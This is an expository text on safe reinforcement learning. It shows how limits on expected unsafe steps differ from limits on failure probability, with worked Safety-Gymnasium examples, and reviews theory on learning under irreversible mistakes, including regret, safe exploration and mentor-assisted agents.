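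Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points for taking a short route with one step in a hazard, and 6 points for taking a long route with no hazard. If the limit is an average of 0.25 unsafe steps per trip, the best policy takes the short route with probability 0.25 and earns an average of 7 points per trip.

For larger problems, most programs replace the limit with a penalty. They maximise the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost, where $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier. They raise $\lambda$ while the average cost is above the limit and lower it when the cost is below. For the delivery robot, the right value of $\lambda$ is 4, because the short route is then worth $10 - 4 = 6$ points, the same as the long one.

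Taking a short route through a hazard on a quarter of trips is a sensible compromise if the hazard is a puddle, but if it is a minefield that destroys any robot that enters, following the same policy means losing a robot on one trip in four.

### What a budget of 25 permits

Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks that OpenAI released in 2019, made this way of scoring safety standard. Robots drive to goals or push boxes among hazards, and in the usual setting each step in contact with a hazard adds a cost of 1. Safety-Gymnasium extended the set in 2023. Researchers who use these tasks report the average total cost per episode, and some also report the cost rate. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) defines the cost rate as the sum of all costs during training divided by the number of training steps.

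*SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) gives the usual limit in Safety-Gymnasium as a cost of 25 per episode. In the experiments in *Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021), an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps. A robot can therefore spend 2.5 percent of a full-length episode in contact with hazards and still meet the limit.

Touching a hazard doesn't end the episode. In one of the driving tasks, a method that Wagner and colleagues tested for comparison had an average cost of 110 per episode, which would be impossible if the first contact ended the episode. Hazards don't damage the simulated robot, so these tasks model harm that can happen repeatedly.

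One policy might spend 25 steps of every 1,000-step episode in a hazard. Another might spend all 1,000 steps in a hazard in 2.5 percent of episodes and avoid hazards in the rest. Both have an expected cost of 25, so both just meet the limit. If a single step in a hazard is fatal, the first policy causes a death in every episode and the second in one episode out of 40 on average.

The limit can also rule out the safer of two policies. If the second policy entered the hazard in 3 percent of episodes instead of 2.5, its expected cost would be 30, which is above the limit. The designer would have to discard it and keep the first policy, which fails in every episode.

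### Bounding the failure probability by the count

An expected count does say something about the failure probability. Let $M$ be the number of unsafe steps in a run. Since $M$ is a whole number, it is at least 1 whenever the run contains a failure, so $\mathbf{1}[M \ge 1] \le M$ in every run. Averaging both sides over runs gives

$$P(M \ge 1) \le \mathbb{E}[M]$$

Wachi and colleagues reach the same result by adding the probabilities of being unsafe at each step. This sum equals the expected number of unsafe steps, and by the union bound, the probability of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed it.

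There is also a bound in the other direction. A run of $N$ steps contains at most $N$ unsafe ones, so

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[M]}{N} \;\le\; P(M \ge 1) \;\le\; \min\{1, \mathbb{E}[M]\}$$

With an expected count of 25 over 1,000 steps, the failure probability can be anywhere from 2.5 to 100 percent, and the two policies above are at those extremes.

The probability that a run enters an unsafe state equals the expected number of unsafe steps per run divided by the average number of unsafe steps in the runs that have any. The expected number is therefore an upper bound on the probability, and it is exact when every failing run has a single unsafe step. If failing runs average 50 unsafe steps, the bound is 50 times too high. A bound of 1 or more is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

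What the cost measures therefore depends on whether the simulator stops at the first violation. If it stops, each run has at most one unsafe step, so the average cost per episode is the failure probability. If the robot carries on, the average cost measures time spent in unsafe states.

A designer could keep the count and tighten the limit. To guarantee a failure probability of at most 1 percent, the limit has to be 0.01 unsafe steps per episode, which is 2,500 times stricter than 25. But this limit also rules out a policy that enters a hazard in one episode out of 10,000 and stays there for all 1,000 steps. That policy has an expected count of 0.1, ten times the limit, although its failure probability is one hundredth of the maximum the designer allowed.

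The bound also requires an undiscounted count, because discounting gives late failures almost no weight.

### Charging only for the first violation

When a failure is permanent, there is a way to keep the linear mathematics and limit the right quantity. Instead of charging for every step spent in the unsafe set, the designer charges 1 for entering it and nothing afterwards. The expected total cost of a run that starts in a safe state is then the failure probability:

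$$P(\tau \le N) = \sum_{s \notin U}\sum_a x(s,a)\,P(U \mid s,a)$$

Here $x(s,a)$ is the expected number of times, without discounting, that the system takes action $a$ in safe state $s$ during the $N$ steps, and $P(U \mid s,a)$ is the probability that taking that action leads directly into the unsafe set. The spacecraft's chance of being lost before it settles into a stable orbit, calculated earlier from its expected days on backup, is an example of this sum.

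The sum is linear in $x$, so a chance constraint on a permanent failure is an expected-cost constraint with a different cost function. For a fixed horizon, the state has to include the time left, because the safest action can depend on it. If the system physically recovers from its failures, the state also needs a flag that records whether a failure has already happened, which doubles the number of states.

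So linearity alone is a poor reason to prefer counting unsafe steps when failure is permanent. The remaining obstacles to limiting the probability of failure are practical. Wachi and colleagues call such limits, known as chance constraints, "quite challenging" to solve directly, and report that most researchers approximate them or add assumptions, for instance that the system follows known linear equations.

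Learning from trial runs is harder too. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, derive a formula for how any score of a whole run changes with the policy's parameters $\theta$. Applied to failure, it gives

$$\nabla_\theta P(\text{failure}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}[\text{failure}]\,\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

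where $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. A program can estimate this average from sample runs. But in its basic form, the formula gives every action in a failed run the same weight, whether or not it contributed to the failure. If one run in 1,000 fails, a batch of 100 runs has a 90 percent chance of containing no failures, and then the estimate is zero.

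A plain count of unsafe steps also has the second problem, since a batch without failures has no unsafe steps to count. A step-by-step cost can be graded, however, so that it begins to rise before the system reaches the unsafe set. Mestres and colleagues found that training on the yes-or-no score tended to stall, "possibly due to its sparse nature", and switched to a graded cost for their robots.

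### Converting one limit into the other

After that switch, a limit on the graded cost can still guarantee a limit on the failure probability. In the simplest version of the conversion by Mestres and colleagues, a run has $N$ steps and $\delta$ is the highest acceptable failure probability. An unsafe step costs $1 - \delta/N$ and a safe step costs $-\delta/N$. Without discounting, the $-\delta/N$ terms sum to $-\delta$ over the run, so an expected total cost of zero or less means that the expected number of unsafe steps is at most $\delta$. By the count bound, the failure probability is then at most $\delta$ too.

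With discounting the guarantee weakens. An unsafe step has a weight of at least $\gamma^{N-1}$, so the true count is at most the discounted count divided by $\gamma^{N-1}$. The discounted count, in turn, is at most the discounted sum of the allowances. Together these give

$$P(\text{failure}) \le \delta\,\kappa, \qquad \kappa = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\gamma^{-k}$$

The factor $\kappa$ is 1 without discounting, but with discounting it grows quickly with the length of the run. The team's humanoid robot made 50 decisions a second in ten-second episodes, so $N = 500$. With their values of $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.1$, $\kappa$ is about 30, and the theorem bounds the failure probability at about 3, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. For their drone, with 1,000 steps and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is about 115.

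A policy can meet the constraint and still fail in every episode, so the weakness isn't only a loose proof. With the humanoid's numbers, the allowances add up to a discounted total of 0.0199. A policy that breaks the safety limit exactly once per episode, always at step 400 (eight seconds in), has a discounted count of 0.0180, which is within that total.

Mestres and colleagues' remedy is to divide the allowance by $\kappa$, which makes the limit 30 times stricter for the humanoid. A $\gamma$ of 0.9996 would reduce $\kappa$ to about 1.1, but they found that a $\gamma$ below 1 worked better in practice.

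Even without discounting, the two limits are not equivalent. Any policy that meets the converted limit on the expected count also meets the chance constraint, but a policy can meet the chance constraint and still exceed the converted limit. For example, if $\delta = 0.1$, a policy that fails in 1 percent of episodes, for 50 steps each time, meets the chance constraint with a failure probability of 0.01, but its expected count is 0.5, five times the converted limit.

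In their robot experiments, Mestres and colleagues used a training method that makes an ordinary learning update when the estimated constraint permits it and a safer one otherwise. They estimated costs over stretches of 24 or 32 steps that began at different points in the episodes. This avoided the theorem's discounting of late violations to almost nothing, but it also means that the theorem doesn't describe the procedure exactly. They acknowledge that the experiments don't meet some of their assumptions and that the robots were safer than the guarantees suggest.

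They scored the policies by the fraction of episodes with at least one violation, which is the right measure for a chance constraint. In simulation, the humanoid walked with far fewer violating episodes than one trained without a constraint and eventually earned a comparable reward. In a squatting task where its base could not drop below 40 centimetres, its policy was safer than those from two standard methods that limit expected cost. It earned more reward than one of them and about the same as the other. A simple penalty in the reward worked about as well when its size was chosen carefully, but the right size varied a lot from task to task. The policies also ran on a real humanoid and a real drone without further training, but these were demonstrations with no measured failure rate.

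The violations in these tests weren't disasters. A humanoid whose base dips to 39 centimetres in a squat hasn't fallen, and the drone's unsafe set begins 10 centimetres from an obstacle. Only contact ends a drone episode. At 100 steps a second, a drone that flies straight into a wall at 1 m/s spends about ten steps inside the margin before it hits, and at 5 m/s about two. A drone that hovers 9 centimetres from the wall for a second collects 100 unsafe steps and is unharmed. Ranking the three by unsafe steps therefore wrongly makes the hovering drone the least safe and the 5 m/s crash the safest. The crashed drones do lose the reward for the rest of the episode, which gives the program a separate reason to avoid crashing.

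### Constraints that must hold in every run

Averages over runs are not the only option. The survey by Wachi and colleagues reviews seven formulations, some of which set a limit at each step or require a limit to hold almost surely, meaning with probability one. Here is how four of the quantities that designers limit come out for the two policies with an expected cost of 25, if the first policy's unsafe steps fall at random times:

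| Quantity under the limit | 25 unsafe steps in every episode | 1,000 unsafe steps in 2.5% of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of unsafe steps | 25 | 25 |
| Chance of being unsafe at any given step | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Chance of at least one unsafe step | 100% | 2.5% |
| Smallest budget that every episode stays within | 25 | 1,000 |

A limit at each step, rather than on the total, doesn't separate the two policies either. The survey states a theorem that such limits imply a chance constraint, but the proof concerns the total count. The implication holds if the limits for all the steps add up to no more than the acceptable failure probability. Limits of 2.5 percent at each of 1,000 steps add up to 25, and since a probability can't exceed 1, they don't limit the overall probability of failure.

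The last row describes an almost-sure constraint on the total cost, and it favours the policy that always fails. To enforce such a constraint, a program can treat the unspent budget as part of the state. The budget $\eta$ starts at $\xi$, and after each step

$$\eta_{h+1} = \frac{\eta_h - c_h}{\gamma}$$

where $c_h$ is the cost at step $h$. A run stays within its budget exactly when $\eta$ never becomes negative. The policy can see how much is left and become more careful as the budget runs out, which is useful for fuel or radiation exposure.

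For an irreversible failure, any budget that allows one unsafe step is too large. Without discounting, this means a budget of 1 or more. With $\gamma = 0.99$, even a budget of 0.5 allows one unsafe step at step 69 or later, when its discounted cost is below 0.5. A budget of zero forbids failure at any step.

Forbidding failure altogether is a reasonable aim in a simulator with bounded noise. With unbounded noise, there may be no policy that satisfies this constraint, just as the worst-case kernel was empty for the drone in normally distributed gusts. A designer choosing between policies then needs to know their failure probabilities.

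### Policies scored both ways

Few papers report both the average cost and the share of bad episodes for the same policies. Those that do show that the two measures can, in practice, lead to different conclusions about how safe a policy is.

In an early example, Ma and colleagues objected that averaging cost over starting states allows some of them to be unsafe if others are safe enough to offset them. They required the expected discounted cost to stay within the limit from every starting state where this was possible, and called the resulting method feasible actor-critic. In two Safety Gym tasks, they aimed for contact with hazards in at most 10 percent of steps. They also ran 100 test episodes per method and called an episode dangerous if it exceeded that limit.

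| Method | Unsafe steps, button task | Dangerous episodes in 100 | Unsafe steps, car task | Dangerous episodes in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible actor-critic | 6.4% | 3 | 6.1% | 8 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 11.1% | 66 | 9.8% | 47 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 10.5% | 52 | 12.3% | 69 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 13.2% | 73 | 16.7% | 77 |

The other three methods limit the average over all starting states. In the car task, PPO-Lagrangian met the target on average, but nearly half of its test episodes missed it. Feasible actor-critic had far fewer dangerous episodes but a lower average return, 7.5 against 11.0 for PPO-Lagrangian.

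An episode with 90 unsafe steps out of 1,000 does not count as dangerous here. Suppose that the 100 test episodes in the button task had the same 6.4 percent rate of unsafe steps and lasted 1,000 steps each. They would contain about 6,400 unsafe steps. The three dangerous episodes could account for at most 3,000 of these, and each of the others for at most 100, so at least 34 more episodes must have included contact with a hazard. If one contact were fatal, at least 37 of the 100 episodes would have ended in disaster, although the paper credits the method with making almost all test episodes safe.

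Even from a single starting state, the method's constraint limits only the expected count, so a policy can meet it by being harmless in most runs and disastrous in a few.

Wagner and colleagues use the stricter definition, in which any violation at all makes an episode unsafe. They compared their method, SB-TRPO, with ten others on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using five random seeds for each. These pairs of results come from three of the tasks, and the last column is the average cost divided by the share of violating episodes:

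| Task | Method | Average cost per episode | Episodes with a violation | Implied cost of a violating episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimming below a speed limit | CUP | 0.14 | 10% | 1.4 |
| | SB-TRPO | 0.87 | 2% | 44 |
| Pushing a box with a car | SB-TRPO | 14 | 29% | 48 |
| | RCPO | 19 | 19% | 100 |
| Driving a simple robot to a goal | SB-TRPO | 18 | 32% | 56 |
| | PCPO | 18 | 19% | 95 |

In the swimming task, CUP's average cost is one-sixth of SB-TRPO's, but its failure probability is five times as high. The two measures also give opposite safety rankings in the pushing task, and in the last task, methods with equal costs have quite different failure probabilities. The results vary a good deal between seeds, so individual comparisons are uncertain. RCPO and PCPO also earned negative rewards in these tasks, so part of their safety came from barely performing them.

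Wagner and colleagues first set the cost limit to zero for all the methods that need one, then retrained four of them with a limit of 15. In the swimming task, the share of episodes without violations fell from 99 to 0.1 percent for constrained policy optimisation, from 97 to 0.9 percent for a related method, and from 33 and 67 percent to zero for the other two. The programs had learned to break the speed limit a little in practically every episode, like the policy with 25 unsafe steps each time. The effect was smaller in a driving task, where one of the four methods became slightly safer.

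A limit on expected cost and a limit on failure probability are equivalent when the limit is zero, the case that Ganai and colleagues covered in their proof. SB-TRPO is designed to reach zero cost. Each training step must achieve a fixed fraction (75 percent in the main tests) of the largest cost reduction possible without changing the policy too much, and any remaining freedom is used to increase the reward. Wagner and colleagues prove that, in a finite decision process, an idealised version converges to the lowest achievable expected cost and the highest reward available at that cost.

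They argue that Lagrangian methods work poorly when the cost limit is zero. The average cost can never fall below zero, so the multiplier $\lambda$ can rise but never fall, and the result depends heavily on its initial value.

In the tests, SB-TRPO completed at least 98 percent of episodes without a violation in three tasks, but only 66 to 79 percent in the four harder ones, where no method came close to perfect safety. Wagner and colleagues suspect that rare cost signals and noisy estimates limit all the methods, and they recommend adding other safeguards before deployment.

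When no policy can achieve zero cost, the choice of cost matters again, because SB-TRPO then moves toward the lowest discounted count of unsafe steps. Suppose only two policies are available. The first fails in 10 percent of runs and spends one step in an unsafe state each time, while the second fails in 1 percent of runs and spends 20 steps there. Without discounting, the expected counts are 0.1 and 0.2, so SB-TRPO would choose the first policy, even though it is ten times as likely to fail. Counting only the first violation in each run would reverse the choice.

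### Measuring the longest violation

Eckel and colleagues also think that total cost hides too much, but they correct for this in the opposite direction. In their view, a long violation does more harm than a few occasional ones, from which a learning program can also learn where the boundary is. Their measure, the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), divides the longest unbroken stretch of unsafe steps in each episode by the episode's length, then averages the largest value from each batch of episodes over training. They calculate it separately for each third of training because most exploration happens early.

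The two policies with an expected cost of 25 have very different EMCCs over batches of ten episodes. If the first policy's unsafe steps are never consecutive, its longest stretch is always one step and its EMCC is 0.001. A batch from the second policy has a 22 percent chance of including an episode spent entirely in the hazard, so its EMCC is 0.22, more than 200 times higher. Ranking the second policy as worse is reasonable for a motor that overheats after a minute of overload, but it is backwards if the first unsafe step is fatal.

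The result also depends on batch size. With one episode per batch, the second policy's EMCC falls to 0.025. Eckel and colleagues list ten episodes per training round for some algorithms in their small navigation task and one for others. If a batch is one round, the same behaviour would score worse under the ten-episode algorithms than under the one-episode algorithms.

Conditional value-at-risk, another measure they use, also ranks the policy that always fails above the one that seldom does. It is the average cost of the worst runs, for instance the worst 2.5 percent, and comes to 25 for the first policy and 1,000 for the second. A measure of the worst cases helps a designer who is worried about disasters only if the cost reflects the damage. If the first unsafe step does all the harm, every failing run should cost the same.

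### Where expected cost is the right limit

When harm is mild and repeatable, like the wear and battery use that Wagner and colleagues mention, one advantage of expected cost over a chance constraint is that it can simply be added up. A company with 1,000 robots that each average 25 unsafe steps a day can expect 25,000 a day in total, even if bad weather makes them all enter unsafe states on the same days. To combine failure probabilities, the company would also need to know how the failures are related.

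Expected cost includes every scratch a parking robot makes, but a chance constraint leaves out lesser harm after the first failure, as does a score based on the worst moment.

An expected count of unsafe steps is easier to estimate than a failure probability in some cases but not others. Because costs add up, a program can learn the expected count from short fragments of episodes, as Mestres and colleagues did, whereas to learn a failure probability it must track whether a failure has already occurred in the episode. The count is also quick to measure when unsafe steps are common and spread out. For the policy that spends 25 steps of every episode in a hazard, a single episode gives the exact count. But for the policy that fails in 2.5 percent of episodes, counting the unsafe steps within each failure adds no information about how often failures happen. An average count over 100 episodes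 therefore has a typical error of 62 percent, the same as the estimate of the policy's failure probability.

A constrained decision process can have several costs, so a designer can set a separate limit for each. The delivery robot could have a budget of 25 steps a day in puddles and a limit of one in a million on its daily probability of entering the minefield.

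## Learning when some mistakes cannot be undone

The delivery robot needs the locations of the mines to keep its daily risk of entering the minefield below one in a million. A reinforcement learning program normally learns what an action does by trying it, but here a single trial can destroy the robot. Most mathematical guarantees about learning avoid this difficulty by assuming that the learner can recover from every mistake.

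### Regret and the untried action

Researchers often judge a learner by its regret, which is the best policy's expected total reward minus the learner's. If regret over $T$ steps grows more slowly than $T$, the average regret per step tends to zero. Suppose a robot loses 1,000 points on bad routes before it settles on the best one. Its average regret is 0.1 points per step after 10,000 steps and 0.001 after a million. The early mistakes stop mattering because the robot can always drive back and take another route.

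That reasoning fails when a mistake is permanent. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". A learner must choose between two actions without knowing which is which. One leads to Heaven, a state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever, and the other leads to Hell, a state that gives no reward forever. If the learner picks the first action with probability $q$, its expected regret over $T$ steps is $(1-q)(T-1)$ when that action leads to Heaven and $q(T-1)$ when it leads to Hell. These add up to $T-1$, so whatever $q$ is, the regret is at least $(T-1)/2$ in one of the two cases.

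Adding a safe third option doesn't help. Suppose the learner can also stay where it is for half a point per step, and that a single unopened door leads either to Heaven or to Hell. If it opens the door after $t$ steps, its regret is $t/2$ if the door leads to Heaven and $(T-t)/2$ if it leads to Hell. These sum to $T/2$ for every $t$, so the larger is at least $T/4$. A learner that never opens the door has $t = T$, so its regret is $T/2$ if the door leads to Heaven.

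Many learning programs also take a random action now and then to discover better options. If the chance of trying a fatal action falls only as $1/(t+1)$ at step $t$, the program is certain to try that action eventually. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, observes that algorithms designed for low regret in sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, where a trap is a state that permanently lowers the reward the learner can earn.

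### How a trap can disappear from the score

Theorists can restore their guarantees by assuming either that the decision process is communicating, so that a route back always exists, or that someone resets the learner after each episode. Less obviously, they can change what they compare the learner with.

Suppose a learner enters Hell on the first of a million steps and never leaves. Its regret is 999,999 relative to a policy that started from the same place and chose Heaven. Under some definitions, however, regret is instead measured against the best policy *in the states the learner actually visits*. Since every action in Hell gives zero reward, the learner's choices there are as good as any, and its regret is zero.

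Kosoy describes a version of regret for learners that work in episodes without resets. The regret of each episode is the reward the learner loses by not acting optimally during that episode, given its earlier actions. With episodes of 100 steps, the learner in Hell has a regret of 99 in the first episode and zero in the other 9,999, an average of about 0.0001 per step. If we count Hell as the unsafe set, the same run has an occupancy of almost 1. An average regret close to zero is therefore no evidence of safety unless regret includes the reward lost because the learner can no longer reach good states.

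### Exploring only where there is a way home

A learner that gives up on finding Heaven can still explore cautiously. Moldovan and Abbeel give it a home state $s_0$ and a recall time $T$, at which it has to stop exploring and go back. They call an exploration policy $\delta$-safe if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ with

$$\mathbb{E}_{\beta}\big[P(\text{reach } s_0 \text{ from } S_T \text{ using } \pi_r)\big] \ge \delta$$

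where $S_T$ is the state at the recall time and $\beta$ describes the learner's beliefs about its environment. A single return policy has to serve for all the environments that the learner considers possible. Knowing that there is a road home to either the north or the south is little use to a robot that can't tell which, if the wrong road is a dead end.

Labeling each state safe or unsafe and avoiding the unsafe ones, as a supervisor does with a viability kernel, doesn't work when safety is a probability. Moldovan and Abbeel show this with a counterexample in which two policies begin with the same action and pass through the same intermediate state, but one is safe at a level of 0.8 and the other is certain to end in an absorbing state. Safety depends on how often a policy visits a state as well as on which states it visits. For example, if a rover has a 5 percent chance of sliding into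 a ravine each time it crosses a ledge, it survives four crossings with probability 0.81 and five with probability 0.77, so a threshold of $\delta = 0.8$ permits four crossings but not five.

Deciding whether any $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case in a manageable time as the problem grows. The proof encodes a standard logic puzzle as an environment in which a way home can exist only if the puzzle has a solution. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore impose a stricter condition that can be checked with linear programming. This condition penalizes uncertainty. If the learner believes a move is possible with probability $p$, the move uses up $2p(1-p)$ of the learner's safety allowance, or 0.18 when $p = 0.9$. They found that this penalty is about twice what is needed, so the method rules out some exploration that would be safe enough.

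They tested it in a simulation of a rover on a real piece of Martian terrain, 2 kilometres by 1, divided into squares of 20 metres. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could easily drive into a crater and never get out. It started with a rough height map from satellite images and improved it by looking around. These are the reductions in the map's entropy, a measure of uncertainty, after 15,000 steps:

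| Required probability of return, $\delta$ | Reduction in the map's entropy |
|---|---|
| none | 3,214 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater. Even the most cautious of the others learned more than twice as much, because it kept moving. No exploration was possible with $\delta = 1$. Some caution therefore helped the rover learn, but beyond that, a higher $\delta$ meant a poorer map.

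However, $\delta$ limits the risk of each plan, not of the whole expedition, because the published algorithm makes a new plan after every step and treats the rover's current position as the new home. If ten successive plans each used the full 2 percent risk allowance, the rover would have only an 82 percent chance of getting back to where it began.

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) proposed a method that needs less computation. The learner starts in a set of states it knows to be safe and assumes that safety changes gradually between nearby states. If a state is at least 5 units above the safety threshold, and safety can't change by more than 1 unit per metre, every state within 5 metres is safe too. The learner enters a new state only if this reasoning shows that the state is safe and there is a safe route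 back. With high probability, it eventually explores everything it can safely reach without breaking the safety limit. But it has to know in advance where each action leads. It will also never find Heaven if Heaven lies beyond a strip of dangerous ground.

### An agent that has to try everything

Low regret is a demanding standard because it compares the learner with what was possible at the start. Strong asymptotic optimality is easier to meet. It requires the agent's expected future reward to approach the best still possible *from its present situation*, with probability one, in every environment a computer could simulate. An agent in Hell meets the requirement in that environment whatever it does.

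Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that even this standard is dangerous. They show that, for an agent that meets it, any given event will, with probability one, either happen or become inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if, after some time, the agent has no more recognisable opportunities to bring it about with any fixed chance of success. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in their word, incapacitated.

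The theorem has two main premises. The first is that the agent's guarantee covers every computable environment, including very strange ones. The second, called "No Heaven", is that no course of action in the agent's actual environment leads to rewards that stay close to the maximum forever.

The proof first shows that the agent must try every plan again and again. Suppose it carries out some plan, such as driving off a cliff, only $n-1$ times, although the opportunity keeps coming up. Now imagine a second environment identical to the real one until the $n$th time the agent carries out the plan, after which every reward is the maximum. A computer could simulate this environment too. The agent never carries out the plan an $n$th time, so its experience is the same in both environments, and by No Heaven its expected reward stays below the maximum. But in the second environment it could get the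 maximum by driving off the cliff once more. It never does, so it isn't asymptotically optimal there, which contradicts the first premise.

If destruction remains accessible, some plan continues to have at least a fixed chance $\varepsilon$ of destroying the agent. The agent survives $m$ separate attempts with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which tends to zero as $m$ grows.

The most natural objection is that an agent need not be optimal in *every* computable environment. There is no reason to believe in a world where the thousandth drive off a cliff leads to paradise, so nobody needs an agent that does well there. Cohen and colleagues largely agree, and conclude that researchers need a different aim. They describe an agent that weighs possibilities by their probability and stops exploring when the odds get too poor. It can safely earn 0.5 points per step, or try an action that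 might begin to yield 1 point at some unknown time. Trying the action at the start has an expected value of 0.59, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If a try at step 100 fails, the agent becomes 99 percent sure that the action will never yield the point, and another try is worth at most 0.46. The agent may be wrong and miss a large reward, so it isn't asymptotically optimal, but an agent that reasons this way can decide not to drive off the cliff.

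Rejecting the No Heaven assumption would achieve less. Cohen and colleagues report that all existing asymptotically optimal agents try everything whether or not the assumption holds.

"Incapacitated" also has a broader meaning here than in ordinary use. An agent counts as incapacitated if engineers have fenced off every cliff, because destruction is then inaccessible to it, even though it may be able to do everything its owners want. The theorem gives no time scale either, so an owner who plans to switch the agent off after ten years still needs to know the chance that it will be destroyed before then.

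Cohen and colleagues also propose an alternative called Mentee. It hands control to a human or other mentor when the expected information from watching is high, and otherwise maximises expected reward under its own beliefs. They prove that the rate at which it hands over control tends to zero and that it eventually collects at least as much reward as the mentor would. In a simulated grid where a fifth of the squares were likely to be permanent traps, the mentor avoided traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed over about 7 percent of its steps and collected more reward than the mentor or any of three asymptotically optimal agents. Its exploration is as safe as the mentor's behaviour, but the moves it makes on its own have no safety guarantee.

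### Asking for help

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, do bound the chance of catastrophe from the agent's own moves. At each step $t$ the agent sees an input $x_t$ and chooses an action $y_t$. Let $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, or one minus the hazard. The objective is the product of these chances, which is the survival probability over $T$ steps. With $\pi^m$ for the mentor's policy, the regret is

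$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)) \;-\; \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$$

They require this total to tend to zero as the horizon $T$ grows. A vanishing average isn't enough. Suppose the mentor never fails and the agent has a hazard of $1/\sqrt{T}$ at every step. As $T$ rises from 100 to 10,000, the hazard, and so the average, falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, but the chance of surviving the whole run falls from about $3 \times 10^{-5}$ to $2 \times 10^{-44}$.

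The agent never observes the hazards, because in life we see only whether a disaster happened, not how likely it was. It can only ask the mentor, who shows it what to do for the current input. It must also become self-sufficient, meaning that the share of steps on which it asks tends to zero.

To manage without constant help, the agent has to apply old answers to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalisation:

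$$\big|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert$$

In words, if the mentor's action was right for input $x'$, using it for a similar input $x$ increases the danger by at most $L$ times the distance between the two inputs. For example, a doctor who knows how to treat a 3-millimetre spot on an X-ray can probably treat a 3.1-millimetre spot the same way.

This assumption alone is too weak. Plaut and colleagues prove that any agent whose rate of asking tends to zero can face a problem where its regret tends to 1. In that problem, the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. They divide the range of inputs into many small sections, each with its own right action, and an answer in one section reveals nothing about the others. With $L = 1$, a million steps, 1,000 questions and 31,600 sections, the agent has to guess in at least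 97 percent of the sections and is wrong about half the time. Each wrong guess has at most a 1 in 63,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, but together the guesses leave the agent only about a 2 percent chance of avoiding one.

The mentor in that construction follows a rule with tens of thousands of unrelated parts. The positive result assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that would be simple enough to learn if no mistake were fatal. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which policies in the class can produce every combination of two actions. The class of rules "operate if the spot is larger than some threshold" has a VC dimension of 1, because no threshold leads a surgeon to operate on a small spot and leave a larger one alone. If the class has a finite VC dimension, the result also requires that the inputs not be too concentrated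 in a few places.

The algorithm has two parts. The first keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor's answers, which keeps the number of mistakes small. The second checks each proposed action before the agent takes it. If the mentor has never chosen that action for a similar enough input, the agent asks the mentor what to do. This check limits the danger of each mistake to $L$ times a small distance, so the total danger is at most the number of mistakes times that limit.

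How quickly the guarantee takes effect depends on $n$, the number of features that describe an input. Apart from constants and logarithms, the regret shrinks as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the share of steps on which the agent asks shrinks as $T^{-1/(4n+2)}$. With one feature, a million steps bring the regret to 0.01 and the share to 10 percent. With ten features, the same number of steps gives 0.52 and 72 percent, and matching the one-feature figures would take $10^{42}$ steps. The theorem therefore shows that safe learning is possible in principle, but its bounds are not useful for inputs as complex as a camera image.

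### Survival and reward together

An agent that only avoids catastrophe may accomplish nothing, so the 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues adds rewards. The decision process may be multichain, with infinitely many states and no resets. The mentor and the agent start from the same state, and each collects rewards on its own path, so an agent that goes to Hell while the mentor goes to Heaven has the full regret of $T-1$.

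The proof splits the regret in two using the reward the mentor would earn in the agent's states. The first part comes from the agent reaching worse states than the mentor, and the second from it choosing worse actions in those states. Plaut and colleagues bound the first part by noting that their agent never sees the hazards, so its behaviour can't depend on them. The earlier guarantee therefore holds for every hazard function that satisfies local generalisation, including ones built from the probabilities of moving between states, so the agent's states stay statistically close to the mentor's. The total regret is at most $T+1$ times the catastrophe regret (measured here as a sum of differences, not a difference of products). If the catastrophe regret tends to zero, the reward lost per step does too.

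Low regret in rewards doesn't by itself rule out ruin. A learner that matches its mentor for 999,000 steps and then destroys itself loses at most 1,000 points out of a million, an average of 0.001 per step. The guarantee against catastrophe covers this case, and it applies to the same algorithm as the new theorem.

Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are "only barely sublinear" when inputs have many features. Both the regret and the number of questions grow roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. With ten features and a million steps, that rate gives an average loss of 0.53 per step, out of a maximum of 1.

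### Doing better than the adviser

Kosoy's delegative learning came earlier and makes different assumptions. The agent has a finite list of $N$ hypotheses, each describing both the environment and how an adviser behaves in it. The adviser must never take an action that reduces the reward achievable in the long run, and in every state it must take an optimal action with at least some small probability. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* had already relaxed the requirement that the optimal action be the adviser's most likely choice.

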